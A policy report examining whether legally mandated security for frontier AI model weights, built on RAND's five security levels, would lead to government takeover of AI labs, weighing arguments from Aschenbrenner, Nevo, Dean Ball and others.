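# Does Mandatory Security for AI Model Weights Lead to Government Takeover of AI Companies?

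## What a security mandate is, and what would count as a takeover

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The core of each model is its weights, a very large file of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. A security mandate would legally require frontier labs to protect their weights to a stated standard. The question in this report is whether such a requirement would lead to the government running the labs.

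People who agree that theft of weights is a serious danger disagree about whether mandatory security leads to government takeover. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that security needs would help bring about a government-led project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Libertarian and industry critics, and commentators such as the policy writer Dean Ball, also think state control is a real possibility, and they dread it. Much of the dispute is about how much of the necessary security only a state can supply, and whether a state that supplies it gets to decide other things too. It's hard to make progress on either point while "security" and "takeover" each cover several different arrangements.

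### What a thief gets

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report concentrates on weights because a single file contains the results of everything expensive about a model, namely the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids these costs and only has to work out the model's architecture, perhaps from the weights themselves, and pay for computers to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the lab applies to its customers. A stolen copy can't be recalled, and by RAND's count one of the leading models of its time, arguably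 two, had already leaked by early 2024.

Labs have a commercial motive to prevent security breaches. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, argued in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that this motive is too weak, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach and will fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. If this is right, it supports a mandate, since requiring every lab to secure its weights removes the competitive disadvantage of going first. The argument alone doesn't support any state control beyond that requirement.

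Research secrets are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. A lab can lock weights in one place, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, and a valuable idea can leak in a conversation at a party. Stolen weights work at once, while a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, though it may then improve every later model. For the question of takeover, the most important difference is how far the protection reaches into people's lives. The paper's upper levels of protection for know-how include reviews of employees' social media, reports on their relationships, limits on travel and even living quarters on site. A law that covers "AI secrets" would therefore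 intrude far more than one that covers weights, even if both are meant to stop the same attacker.

Guarding weights is also different from restricting who may use a model. Chatbot customers receive answers without getting access to the weights, so a lab could meet a strict weight-security standard and still serve customers anywhere. The two overlap somewhat because attackers can train an imitation on a model's answers, which is why RAND's measures include limits on how many queries one account may make. These limits don't require the government to decide who may use the model.

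### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes everything required by the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
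| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews, rewards for reported bugs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Central storage, copy-resistant software between staff and weights, several people's approval for sensitive actions |
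| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers of defense |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

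RAND is less confident about the top of the scale. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers its level is meant to stop, whereas for SL5 one "could plausibly" claim as much. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach and added that the full set of measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Arguments about nationalization rely heavily on that sentence, but "assistance" could mean anything from a briefing to troops stationed on site. The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also described the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a legislator who wanted a mandate would have to choose the level, the models it applies to and who checks compliance.

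In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the labs, published a first attempt at a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It adapts the US government's rules for buildings that hold classified intelligence by removing the government's role. The company's own chief security officer or site manager approves the building, and five tiers of private vetting replace security clearances, the government's permissions to handle classified information. The standard presents this vetting as the strongest approximation a private company can manage, but lists whether it is good enough as an open question. If it isn't, a lab may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal authority.

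So the hardest part of SL5 to do privately may be vetting people. Nevo's essay for IFP adds two other candidates, security testing and data center construction. Commercial testers cannot replicate state agencies' attack techniques, so Nevo wanted the National Security Agency and its sister agencies to attack the labs' systems every quarter as a drill. Nevo also thought it unlikely that anyone would build an SL5 data center without government support.

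### Standards, help, control and ownership

People in this debate often conflate four arrangements. Under a *security standard with audits*, the law states what protection a lab must achieve, and auditors check that it does. Under *government help*, agencies do what the lab cannot do for itself, such as screening staff, sharing intelligence about spies or running quarterly test attacks. *Government control of access or release* lets officials decide who may use a model or whether it may be released at all. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the US government's temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 as an early case of such control. Under *state ownership*, which is what nationalization ordinarily means, the government owns the company or its assets.

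A state can adopt any of these without the others. The plainest recent call for ownership, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), argues on economic grounds that if investors decide the labs have no financial value, the US should turn them into national labs under democratic control. In Nevo's proposal for IFP, government help includes a form of ownership. The government would own and run SL5 data centers, costing tens of billions of dollars, through public-private partnerships. A lab that trained its models there would be the government's tenant. Its shareholders would still own the company, and the lease would determine whether the government also gained a say over the models.

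The term "soft nationalization" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In the Cairo Review essay, it refers to government control over companies that stay private. The essay describes increasing levels of control. The state first gains visibility through reporting duties, model evaluations and security requirements. It then sets conditions on training and deployment, followed by classified development work, secure facilities and government direction of computing capacity. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer instead uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes or "partnerships" that share the wealth, and "hard" nationalization to mean outright government ownership.

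These meanings can classify the same policy differently. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. If that half carried no votes, it would be soft nationalization in Thierer's sense but would leave management alone. A government veto over releases, with no shares, would be soft nationalization in the control sense but not in Thierer's. Security requirements are the lowest rung of the ladder in the control sense, so anyone who uses the term this way counts a security mandate as the start of nationalization before giving any evidence that the higher rungs follow.

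### Five decisions

It seems better to ask who decides. Takeover here means that the state makes the main decisions of a frontier lab, whoever owns the shares. Five decisions cover most of what running a lab involves:

- who is hired
- what is researched
- who may use the model
- when it is released
- who gets the profit

One of the first four has moved to the state when the lab needs approval to go ahead from an official who is free to refuse. Profit has moved to the state when the state takes a share beyond ordinary tax.

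The words "free to refuse" matter most here. A building inspector who must pass any building that meets the code does not decide what business goes on inside it, and an auditor who must certify any lab that meets a published standard is in much the same position. But an official who can refuse on a private judgment of the national interest could use that power to influence what the lab does.

A workable threshold for a takeover is that three of the five decisions about the lab's most capable models move from the lab to the government. One is clearly too few. American drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but hardly anyone thinks the agency runs them. The choice of three is a judgment call, and there is a respectable case for giving research more weight than the other four, since a state that can block things but cannot say what to build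 is still closer to a strict regulator than to a manager.

### One lab under three regimes

Take an invented company, Larkfield, with 1,500 employees, private shareholders and one model that foreign spies would dearly like to have.

| Decision | (a) Audited standard | (b) Compulsory clearances for staff and sites | (c) Classified weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is hired | Larkfield | State, for posts that need clearance | State, for posts that need clearance |
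| What is researched | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield, under heavy constraint |
| Who may use the model | Larkfield | Larkfield | State |
| When it is released | Larkfield, once it meets the standard | Larkfield, once it meets the standard | State |
| Who gets the profit | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| *Who owns the company* | *Shareholders* | *Shareholders* | *Shareholders* |

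**(a) An audited standard.** Suppose the law requires SL3. Larkfield moves its weights to central storage, hires more security engineers and lets auditors in every year. This costs money and slows people down, but no decision passes to the government. A law requiring SL5 could do more. RAND thought that labs needed more research before they could serve customers from a model and still meet SL5. If the law required SL5 before release and that research had not yet succeeded, Larkfield could not sell its model, even though no official had refused anything. Under the test, the decision would still be Larkfield's, but for its shareholders the result would be almost the same as a government refusal. The test is weakest in this case, and a mandate's level and timing can matter as much as who enforces it.

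**(b) Compulsory clearances.** Here the state must clear staff who work near the weights and approve the sites where they work. This gives the state some control over hiring, and how much depends on the design. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorized access to the weights to the low tens. If only those people needed clearance, the state could veto hires for perhaps 30 of Larkfield's 1,500 posts. By contrast, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would put every access point to the protected research network inside a guarded zone, where anyone without the highest tier of vetting needs a constant escort. If government clearances replaced the draft's private vetting, an agency could turn away almost any researcher who does frontier work. Larkfield would still choose its projects, customers and release dates, though a project can stall when the one person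 who understands it fails to get a clearance.

**(c) Classification.** Suppose the state classifies both the weights and the running model. Only people whom officials approve may then use the model, so the state controls the choice of customers and the date of any release. Together with hiring, that makes three of the five, which reaches the threshold. Control of research shifts partly to the state. Larkfield still proposes the projects, but officials control which of its staff may learn the results, and if government agencies are the only customers left, they will steer the work through their orders. The shareholders keep their shares and the profit on whatever sales the state permits.

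Whether this case counts as a takeover depends largely on the assumption that the state classifies the running model as well as the file. If the state classified only the file and let Larkfield answer the public's questions through a guarded connection, the company could keep control of use and release, and the case would look much more like compulsory clearances. Someone who thinks that a power to refuse falls short of running the company could also reject the takeover label until officials start setting the research agenda themselves.

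## The argument that securing AGI requires a government project

Aschenbrenner made his case in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one chapter he describes how easily a foreign state could rob the labs. In another, *IV. The Project*, he predicts what Washington will do about it. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive work, will decide which states hold military power.
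2. Its weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the superintelligence.
3. Rival states will therefore make stealing the weights a top priority.
4. No company can stop them alone.
5. So the state will take charge.

The first step is a strong forecast. Aschenbrenner expects that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. The second step is a fact about software. If his forecast is right, the third step follows easily. The fourth is narrower than it looks, because he expects private companies to fail only against an all-out effort by a state like China, the kind of attack for which RAND defined SL5. He thinks they could probably hold off ordinary industrial espionage, much as secretive trading firms do.

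For this fourth step, Aschenbrenner relies heavily on one unnamed security expert. The expert estimated that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority, and that only something like a government project would cut the chance of theft below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner gives no method for the estimate, and because RAND's experts disagreed so widely about SL5, one person's estimate is weak evidence. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts were right, a government project wouldn't cut the chance below 10 percent either.

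The better support is the list of measures that *Situational Awareness* gives for state-proof security. Data centers would be cut off from outside networks and guarded and fortified like the most secure military bases, whether they train a model or serve it. Researchers would work in SCIFs, the shielded rooms in which officials handle classified material. They would need clearances and would face integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would keep attacking the system to find its weaknesses. A company can do a fair amount of this on its own, including the network isolation and the approvals, but the list does show that it needs the state for some things. A company can't threaten a leaker with prison or order the NSA to attack its systems, and it has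 no experience of running spies.

### What Aschenbrenner predicts

In these forecasts, the mood in Washington turns somber around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, and officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project is under way by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. Superintelligence follows by 2030.

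In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the Project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though he allows that it might. He thinks it more likely that the labs, the big cloud companies and the government will form a joint venture through defense contracts, and that the labs will merge into it more or less "voluntarily". He compares the result to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

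The comparison to Boeing understates the government control that Aschenbrenner predicts. The Pentagon decides what Boeing builds for it and who else may buy the result, but Boeing also runs a civilian business as it likes. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to return to civilian products only once "the initial peril has passed". Until then, he expects the merged lab to have one product and the government to be "at the helm". The government would decide what the lab researches, who uses the model and when anyone else gets it, and security clearances would give it control over much of the hiring. This would be a government takeover of the lab's decisions, even if the shareholders still owned the company.

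Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project to make two points. The first is that a slow start is not evidence against a later government project. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. The same reasoning makes the forecast hard to disprove before 2028. The second point is that secrecy can work. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement on graphite, so German physicists who had got the same measurement wrong had nothing to check it against, and their bomb program pursued an approach that failed. But a fellow physicist, Leo Szilard, had pressed Fermi to keep quiet before the full-scale project existed, so Aschenbrenner's best example of successful secrecy is a voluntary one, though keeping a paper out of a journal is much easier than keeping out a spy agency.

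### Inevitable, necessary or desirable

Aschenbrenner makes three claims about the Project that call for different evidence. His main claim is that it will happen whether anyone likes it or not. He compares it to the spring of 2020, when officials dismissed Covid for weeks and then Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The Covid response shows that governments can act abruptly when they are frightened, but not that they take over the firms involved, and emergency spending alone wouldn't be a takeover.

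He also claims that security alone is "in some sense" enough to make the Project necessary. This claim matters most for a security mandate and is the easiest to refute, because it fails if a private lab can reach adequate security with some help.

The third claim is that the Project would be better than the alternatives, for reasons that go beyond preventing theft. Aschenbrenner doesn't want a chief executive to command what amounts to a superweapon. He trusts courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders more than the labs' special governance structures, which he says "collapsed the first time they were tested". He thinks competing startups will cut corners on safety, whereas a single project could use some of its lead over China to work more carefully. Pooling resources would also speed up development. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, Epoch AI estimated that just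 putting the country's AI computing power under one organization would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year, and that a still larger national project would cost less per year, as a share of GDP, than NASA did during the Apollo program.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach objects that these positions are inconsistent, since a libertarian would not support nationalization. The objection has some force against the third claim but little against the first, because someone can predict nationalization without wanting it. Aschenbrenner does blur prediction and preference, though, when he reasons that if the Project is coming anyway, it had better come early.

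### The state's monopoly on force

The economist Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning theft. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, written in early 2026 during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, starts from the idea that governing depends on a monopoly on force. A government whose army would lose to a private militia can no longer make laws or protect anyone. People in the industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so a company that keeps full control of it is asking to own a private nuclear arsenal. Smith thinks no state of any kind will allow that, and he expects governments to try to seize control "in some way" as soon as AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

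If Smith is right, a security mandate has little effect on whether the government takes over AI labs. A lab with perfect security would threaten the state just as much as one with poor security, and arguably more. Repealing every security rule therefore wouldn't prevent a takeover.

But a monopoly on force doesn't usually require the state to run the arms makers. Private companies build American bombers, and the law stops citizens from owning a tank with a working gun. Smith's own title calls for regulation, which could stop well short of takeover. *Situational Awareness* gives a good reply in a footnote: private firms make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. A lab can't work that way, because once it has trained a model, it has the finished product on its own computers. Smith's argument therefore depends on whether AI really becomes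 comparable to a warhead. If it does, the usual arrangement with contractors isn't available, and the argument looks strong.

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises but denies that a government project follows. He thinks nuclear weapons are the exception and that a general AI model is more like electricity, an input that becomes militarily useful only after the armed forces add their own tools and secret information. Every tank depends on electricity, yet the government never took over the industry. It buys electricity like everyone else and keeps secret only the last few steps of making a weapon.

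Unlike an electricity industry, an AI model can be stolen by copying a file, which weakens the comparison. The comparison also gets weaker as models can do more unaided. Smith's stated reason for calling AI agents weapons was that they had begun to carry out long tasks reliably. Tabarrok seems right about a model that needs a staff of military engineers before it can hurt anyone, but if a model could plan and run a cyber campaign by itself, I expect officials would think of a warhead before electricity.

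### Does needing help mean taking orders?

The argument's fifth step does not follow from its fourth. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) accept the fourth step. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and they write that labs face threats from states that no single company can meet alone. But their remedies would leave the labs in charge of themselves. Government would share classified intelligence about attackers, pay for protections that no company can justify commercially, and help adapt personnel vetting to AI work. Their experts ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important item. Only a government can carry out such a strategy, and it can do so without a presence in the labs. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells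 security testing to labs and governments, which gives them a commercial interest in such partnerships.

The reply is that a government providing this much help gains power over the companies it helps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, sketches a partnership between the US, its allies and private companies in which the US national security community would run physical, cyber and personnel security. Vetting could cover staff members' finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, and staff might need approval to attend a conference abroad. Some of these checks might count as discrimination if a company made them without a government mandate, which adds a legal reason to the practical one for hiring decisions to move to the state first.

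Still, hiring is only one of the five decisions. An agency that guards the building and clears the staff could threaten to withdraw its guards or clearances to get its way on research or release. The terms of the arrangement determine whether it may do so, and preventing theft doesn't require terms that allow it. Aschenbrenner's stronger reasons for government command are the ones he shares with Smith, about who should hold such a weapon.

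### Can a private lab get there?

The SL5 Task Force is the main attempt to find out. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it, and its participants include the labs' security staff, data center operators, chip suppliers and government specialists. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it aims to enable American labs to implement SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to have that option by 2028 or 2029.

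The Task Force doesn't claim that labs can manage without the government. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, needs industry and government to work together. But she thought the government's usual methods would cripple a lab, because clearances take too long and strict separation of teams would reduce productivity too much. She added that many essential engineers are not US citizens, and hardly any want to move to the desert. She wanted to adapt what the government already has and develop whatever is missing.

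The serious objection to this plan is that it may take too long. Thiergart guessed in 2025 that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the default path, SL5 will come only after AI has begun to automate AI research, which is when Aschenbrenner most fears a theft.

However, a government project would face many of the same delays. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips lack some of the protections SL5 needs, and that chip designers need years to add them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect data that an attacker has doctored to corrupt a model. Government control fixes neither problem. Government money and priority might shorten the wait, but a state can supply both to private labs. State authority would make the clearest difference in vetting.

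### The state's own record

The government's own security record is mixed. Aschenbrenner's list of successful intrusions includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, yet he counts clearances among the things only the state can provide. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect but says nobody else has the infrastructure or the know-how. That answer is fair as far as it goes, since the state only has to do better than a startup, and a personnel database is easier to breach than a weapons laboratory.

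*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives more reason for doubt, although it is otherwise sympathetic to a national project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and lab researchers. They report that the ordinary Top Secret clearance process is too slow and misses information that anyone could find in public sources. They think good private background checks could be faster and better, with the government certifying the results. If so, the state's main contribution to vetting might be legal authority, which a statute or an executive order could lend to a lab.

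### Whether the researchers would stay

A state can take control of a lab and still fail to get what it wanted. The blogger jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* draws on a few years of technical work at such a lab. It describes a hypothetical conflict in which the government forces a lab to remove its model's refusals. Employees stop working late. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams need reorganizing. Investors become alarmed, and the government bails the company out and demands board seats in return. Classified work divides the staff into those with clearances and those without. By the end, the state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

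This is only a scenario, but one real case also suggests that money and computers aren't enough to catch up with the leading labs. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, by jhallard's account in early 2026, still hadn't caught up.

Aschenbrenner's side has three replies. Researchers can quit one coerced lab because its rivals will hire them, but if all the labs merged, there would be no rivals to join. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best researchers regard the work as a calling and would put up with remote sites and surveillance rather than miss it. And Aschenbrenner expects AI to do most of the research eventually, so a walkout would matter less. On his timetable, though, the Project starts about a year before that happens, when it still badly needs its few hundred researchers. Vetting could exclude some of them even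 if nobody resigned. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad.

### Does the forecast help to cause the Project?

Predicting a Manhattan Project for AGI can make one more likely by changing what officials do. If people in Washington come to believe that such a project is inevitable and that China is about to start one, a slower or more cooperative approach begins to look naive, and each country's preparations give the other a reason to hurry. The timing of events in 2024 suggests that the prediction may have had some influence. Harris and Harris say the idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years and reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essays in June 2024. By the end of that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

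However, they also say that a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside on a lab tour and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier AI research. This happened during research for their March 2024 report, before the essays came out, and others were already saying the same. So Aschenbrenner didn't invent the demand, though he probably did a good deal to spread it. The objection still seriously weakens the claim that a government project is "inevitable", because people could decide against an outcome that depends partly on how many of them expect it.

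### What a badly run project could do

Harris and Harris share Aschenbrenner's alarm about the labs but worry more than he does about the government's competence. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated all the labs. They also describe an attack, with the details redacted, that could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months for about $20,000 to $30,000. The redactions and anonymous sources make such claims hard to check.

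Yet most of the energy, defense and national security specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run a superintelligence project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore have the responsible department, probably the Department of Energy, only supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Private labs would build the system, and investors would share in the returns. But Harris and Harris also want project leaders to sign off on risky training runs and all personnel to have security clearances. If officials held those powers, along with a say over which models were safe to sell, the project would probably meet the threshold for a takeover even if the government didn't manage it day to day.

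Secrecy carries a danger of its own, because limiting how many people know about the project also makes it harder to oversee. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution to restrain whoever commands superintelligence, but Harris and Harris think the framers did not design it for that much power. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They also conclude that defenses alone would not be enough, so the project would need to run offensive operations against rival programs from its first day, which would risk escalation. Everyone they consulted agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it, so it could not be concealed like the original Manhattan Project, which was kept secret even from the vice president.

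Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise, but warns that a careless or insecure one could do more harm to national security than leaving things as they are. She proposes seven safeguards:

- fast channels for reporting dangerous capabilities, with protection for dissenters
- rules for pausing, which technical staff as well as leaders could trigger
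- an expert board with legal power from Congress to approve or block new training runs
- internal auditors and a separate team to monitor risk
- a division to track rival countries and prepare for crises, including theft of the weights
- research on ways to verify international agreements
- limits on how far AI may take over the research itself

She also wants the project's leaders to keep the option of giving up the race if the evidence shows that they can't build AGI safely. That would be hard for an organization whose founders had justified it by the need to beat China. This is one reason her board would need its own authority from Congress, so that it could decide whether to stop independently of the people who promised to win.

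## The warning that security rules bring nationalization by stealth

Aschenbrenner expects a frightened government to take charge of the labs fairly suddenly. Other people worry that the government will gain control gradually, without anyone ever deciding to nationalize the labs. It starts with a law that requires labs to withstand attacks by foreign states. No lab can do that alone, so each has to ask the government for clearances, intelligence about attackers and test attacks. Because only the government can supply this help, officials can put a lab in breach of the law by withholding it, which gives them a veto over the lab. At first they use the veto only to prevent theft, but later they use it to influence what the lab researches, whom it serves and when it releases a model.

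This argument combines several claims. The writers who warn of state control mostly defend one of these claims, and many of them aren't writing about security.

The mandate matters most at the end of the chain. A lab that wanted SL5 protection for its own reasons would need the same help from the state, but it could reject the state's terms and settle for weaker security. Once the law requires SL5, a lab that rejects the terms must close down or break the law. The danger comes from making the standard compulsory when only the state can supply the help needed to meet it. A legislature could avoid this by accepting private vetting of the kind Thiergart and colleagues drafted, or by excusing a lab when an agency delays its clearances. A mandate set at SL3 would hardly start the chain, since a lab can meet that level with ordinary commercial help.

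### Levers pulled one after another

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay by the research group Convergence Analysis, describes in detail how the government could gain control of AI companies by degrees. The group uses the term to mean government control, and it calls each means of control a policy lever. It thinks outright nationalization is unlikely because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, their labs are closely tied to the rest of their businesses, and officials would fear losing the American lead. The group expects the government to use more of these levers as its worries about national security grow.

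Most of the thirteen sets of levers run from mild to severe. The cybersecurity set begins with incident reporting, followed by required practices for protecting weights, physical security rules and audits in which government hackers attack the lab. The levers for staff begin with clearances, followed by limits on foreign travel, government employment and, in the extreme case, conscription. Those for customers start with a list of the lab's major clients and end with a federal agency as the only distributor.

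The group offers three invented scenarios to show what might make a government move from one lever to the next. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers with salaries in the tens of millions, and the US government restricts researchers' travel and places permanent liaisons in the labs. In 2029, after receiving intelligence about Chinese drone swarms, the government makes clearances compulsory, takes seats on the labs' boards and requires permits for advanced chips. In 2035, a biotech startup finds that its AI can design viruses to kill particular ethnic groups, and the government buys the company outright.

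In all three scenarios, the push comes from a new danger, and a weight-security rule never triggers the next step. Two details do fit the stealth argument. The liaisons first have to identify which researchers the travel limits should cover, so one control creates a need for another, and the chip permits follow because earlier export controls have failed. But the scenarios mostly describe fear of AI as the common cause of both an early security rule and harsher controls later, which would arrive even without the rule. If that is how it works, blocking the mandate wouldn't prevent the takeover.

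### What Dean Ball has objected to

Ball has warned about state control while working for four different employers. In January 2025, From the New World's *Dean Ball* introduced him as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. That month he attacked the diffusion rule, the Biden administration's late attempt to control where advanced AI chips and model weights could go.

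Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Diffusion Confusion* that "rules beget more rules, and complexity begets more complexity". In 2022 the US restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data. Nvidia then sold China chips that computed just as well but had slower links. The 2023 rules closed that gap, but Chinese companies could still route orders through countries like Singapore, so the diffusion rule added another 168 pages. He complained that the whole regime had grown "without a single member of Congress voting for anything".

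This essay also contains his most direct comment on weight security. Under the rule, a company that wanted to run a large closed American model in a foreign data center needed a license, which required the data center's operator to meet strict cybersecurity standards and watch its customers for forbidden uses. Ball suspected that the same standards would become the norm in American data centers too, and called the rule "probably a backdoor to domestic policymaking". He thought dropping the restrictions on weights would be an easy win for the incoming Trump administration. He also appears to have written, in a reply under the essay on Hyperdimensional, that Washington "obsesses over model weights to an unhealthy degree".

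The license combines protection of weights with supervision of customers, which fits the stealth argument. However, officials wrote both into the same rule from the start, so neither grew out of the other. Ball's history of the chip rules is better evidence of growth, because each round led to the next. A weight-security standard would probably grow too, since attackers look for gaps just as chip buyers do. But it could require much stricter physical and network security without ever regulating whom companies serve. Ball conceded that the path he disliked may have been politically unavoidable.

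Ball then joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as senior policy adviser for AI, the title he gave on Bluesky (Ball, 2025), and was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan. He later said that one passage of the plan alludes to "the military commandeering all the data centers in the country" during a national crisis. Officials could therefore consider an emergency takeover of computing power without any weight-security mandate.

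By March 2026 Ball was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and the Pentagon was threatening to blacklist Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" because the company wouldn't drop two limits on military use of its model. His Hyperdimensional essay *Clawed* calls this an attack on private property. Ball read the threat as a message to every company: "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He thought the Pentagon had a fair objection to Anthropic's limits but should simply have canceled the contract. The essay doesn't discuss weight security, but it bears on whether a lab can refuse government demands, because the state tried to punish a refusal with powers unrelated to any security standard.

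Ball's alternative to state ownership is to regulate AI companies as entities, much as governments regulate banks, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of an interview from the same month. Under this approach, the law places duties on the company as a whole, and supervisors check how it manages its risks instead of licensing its products one by one. A duty to guard weights would fit easily into such a system. But bank supervisors exercise considerable judgment, and a supervisor who looks broadly at a lab's risks could interfere in more decisions than an auditor with a checklist for weight security.

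There is also some tension with the January 2025 comments. A reader had compared the diffusion rule to the US requirement that banks check their customers for money laundering, and called it pseudo-nationalization. The reply, again apparently Ball's, was "It is totally pseudo nationalizing them!" If making banks police their customers is already partial nationalization, bank-style regulation needs clear limits before it counts as an alternative to nationalization.

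In June 2026, as Ball was leaving the foundation for OpenAI, he criticized a new executive order in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Under the order, intelligence agencies, in practice mainly the NSA, would test models against classified standards before release. The program was voluntary, and Ball praised the NSA's skill, but he feared "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated" and the public doesn't know which models exist. He also thought the secrecy would lead to worse decisions, because a few overloaded officials would be working alone on questions that a whole society could work out in the open.

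This objection is to secret testing of what models can do, which differs from protecting their weights. Still, it gives the stealth argument some of its best support, because the NSA is also the agency that Nevo wanted to send into the labs every quarter to test their defenses. An agency that does both jobs would find it easier to let its opinion about a model's release affect its opinion about the lab's security.

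Later that month, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball pointed out that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". This suggests that a veto over customers could lead to greater state control, because a lab that can't sell widely can't pay for its next model, and the state may then be the only buyer left with enough money.

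By July, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) described Ball as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. OpenAI would have to obey any security mandate, though Ball had made most of these arguments before he joined. He is a strong critic of arbitrary state power over AI, but little beyond the January 2025 essay supports citing him against security mandates as such.

### Other warnings

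Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, also argues against something other than security rules: state ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing. He says markets discover which ideas work, whereas officials who co-own AI systems would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would accept "generally applicable regulations" instead. A security standard that treats all frontier labs alike could qualify, because it doesn't require officials to choose among companies, although a very expensive standard would favor the richest labs.

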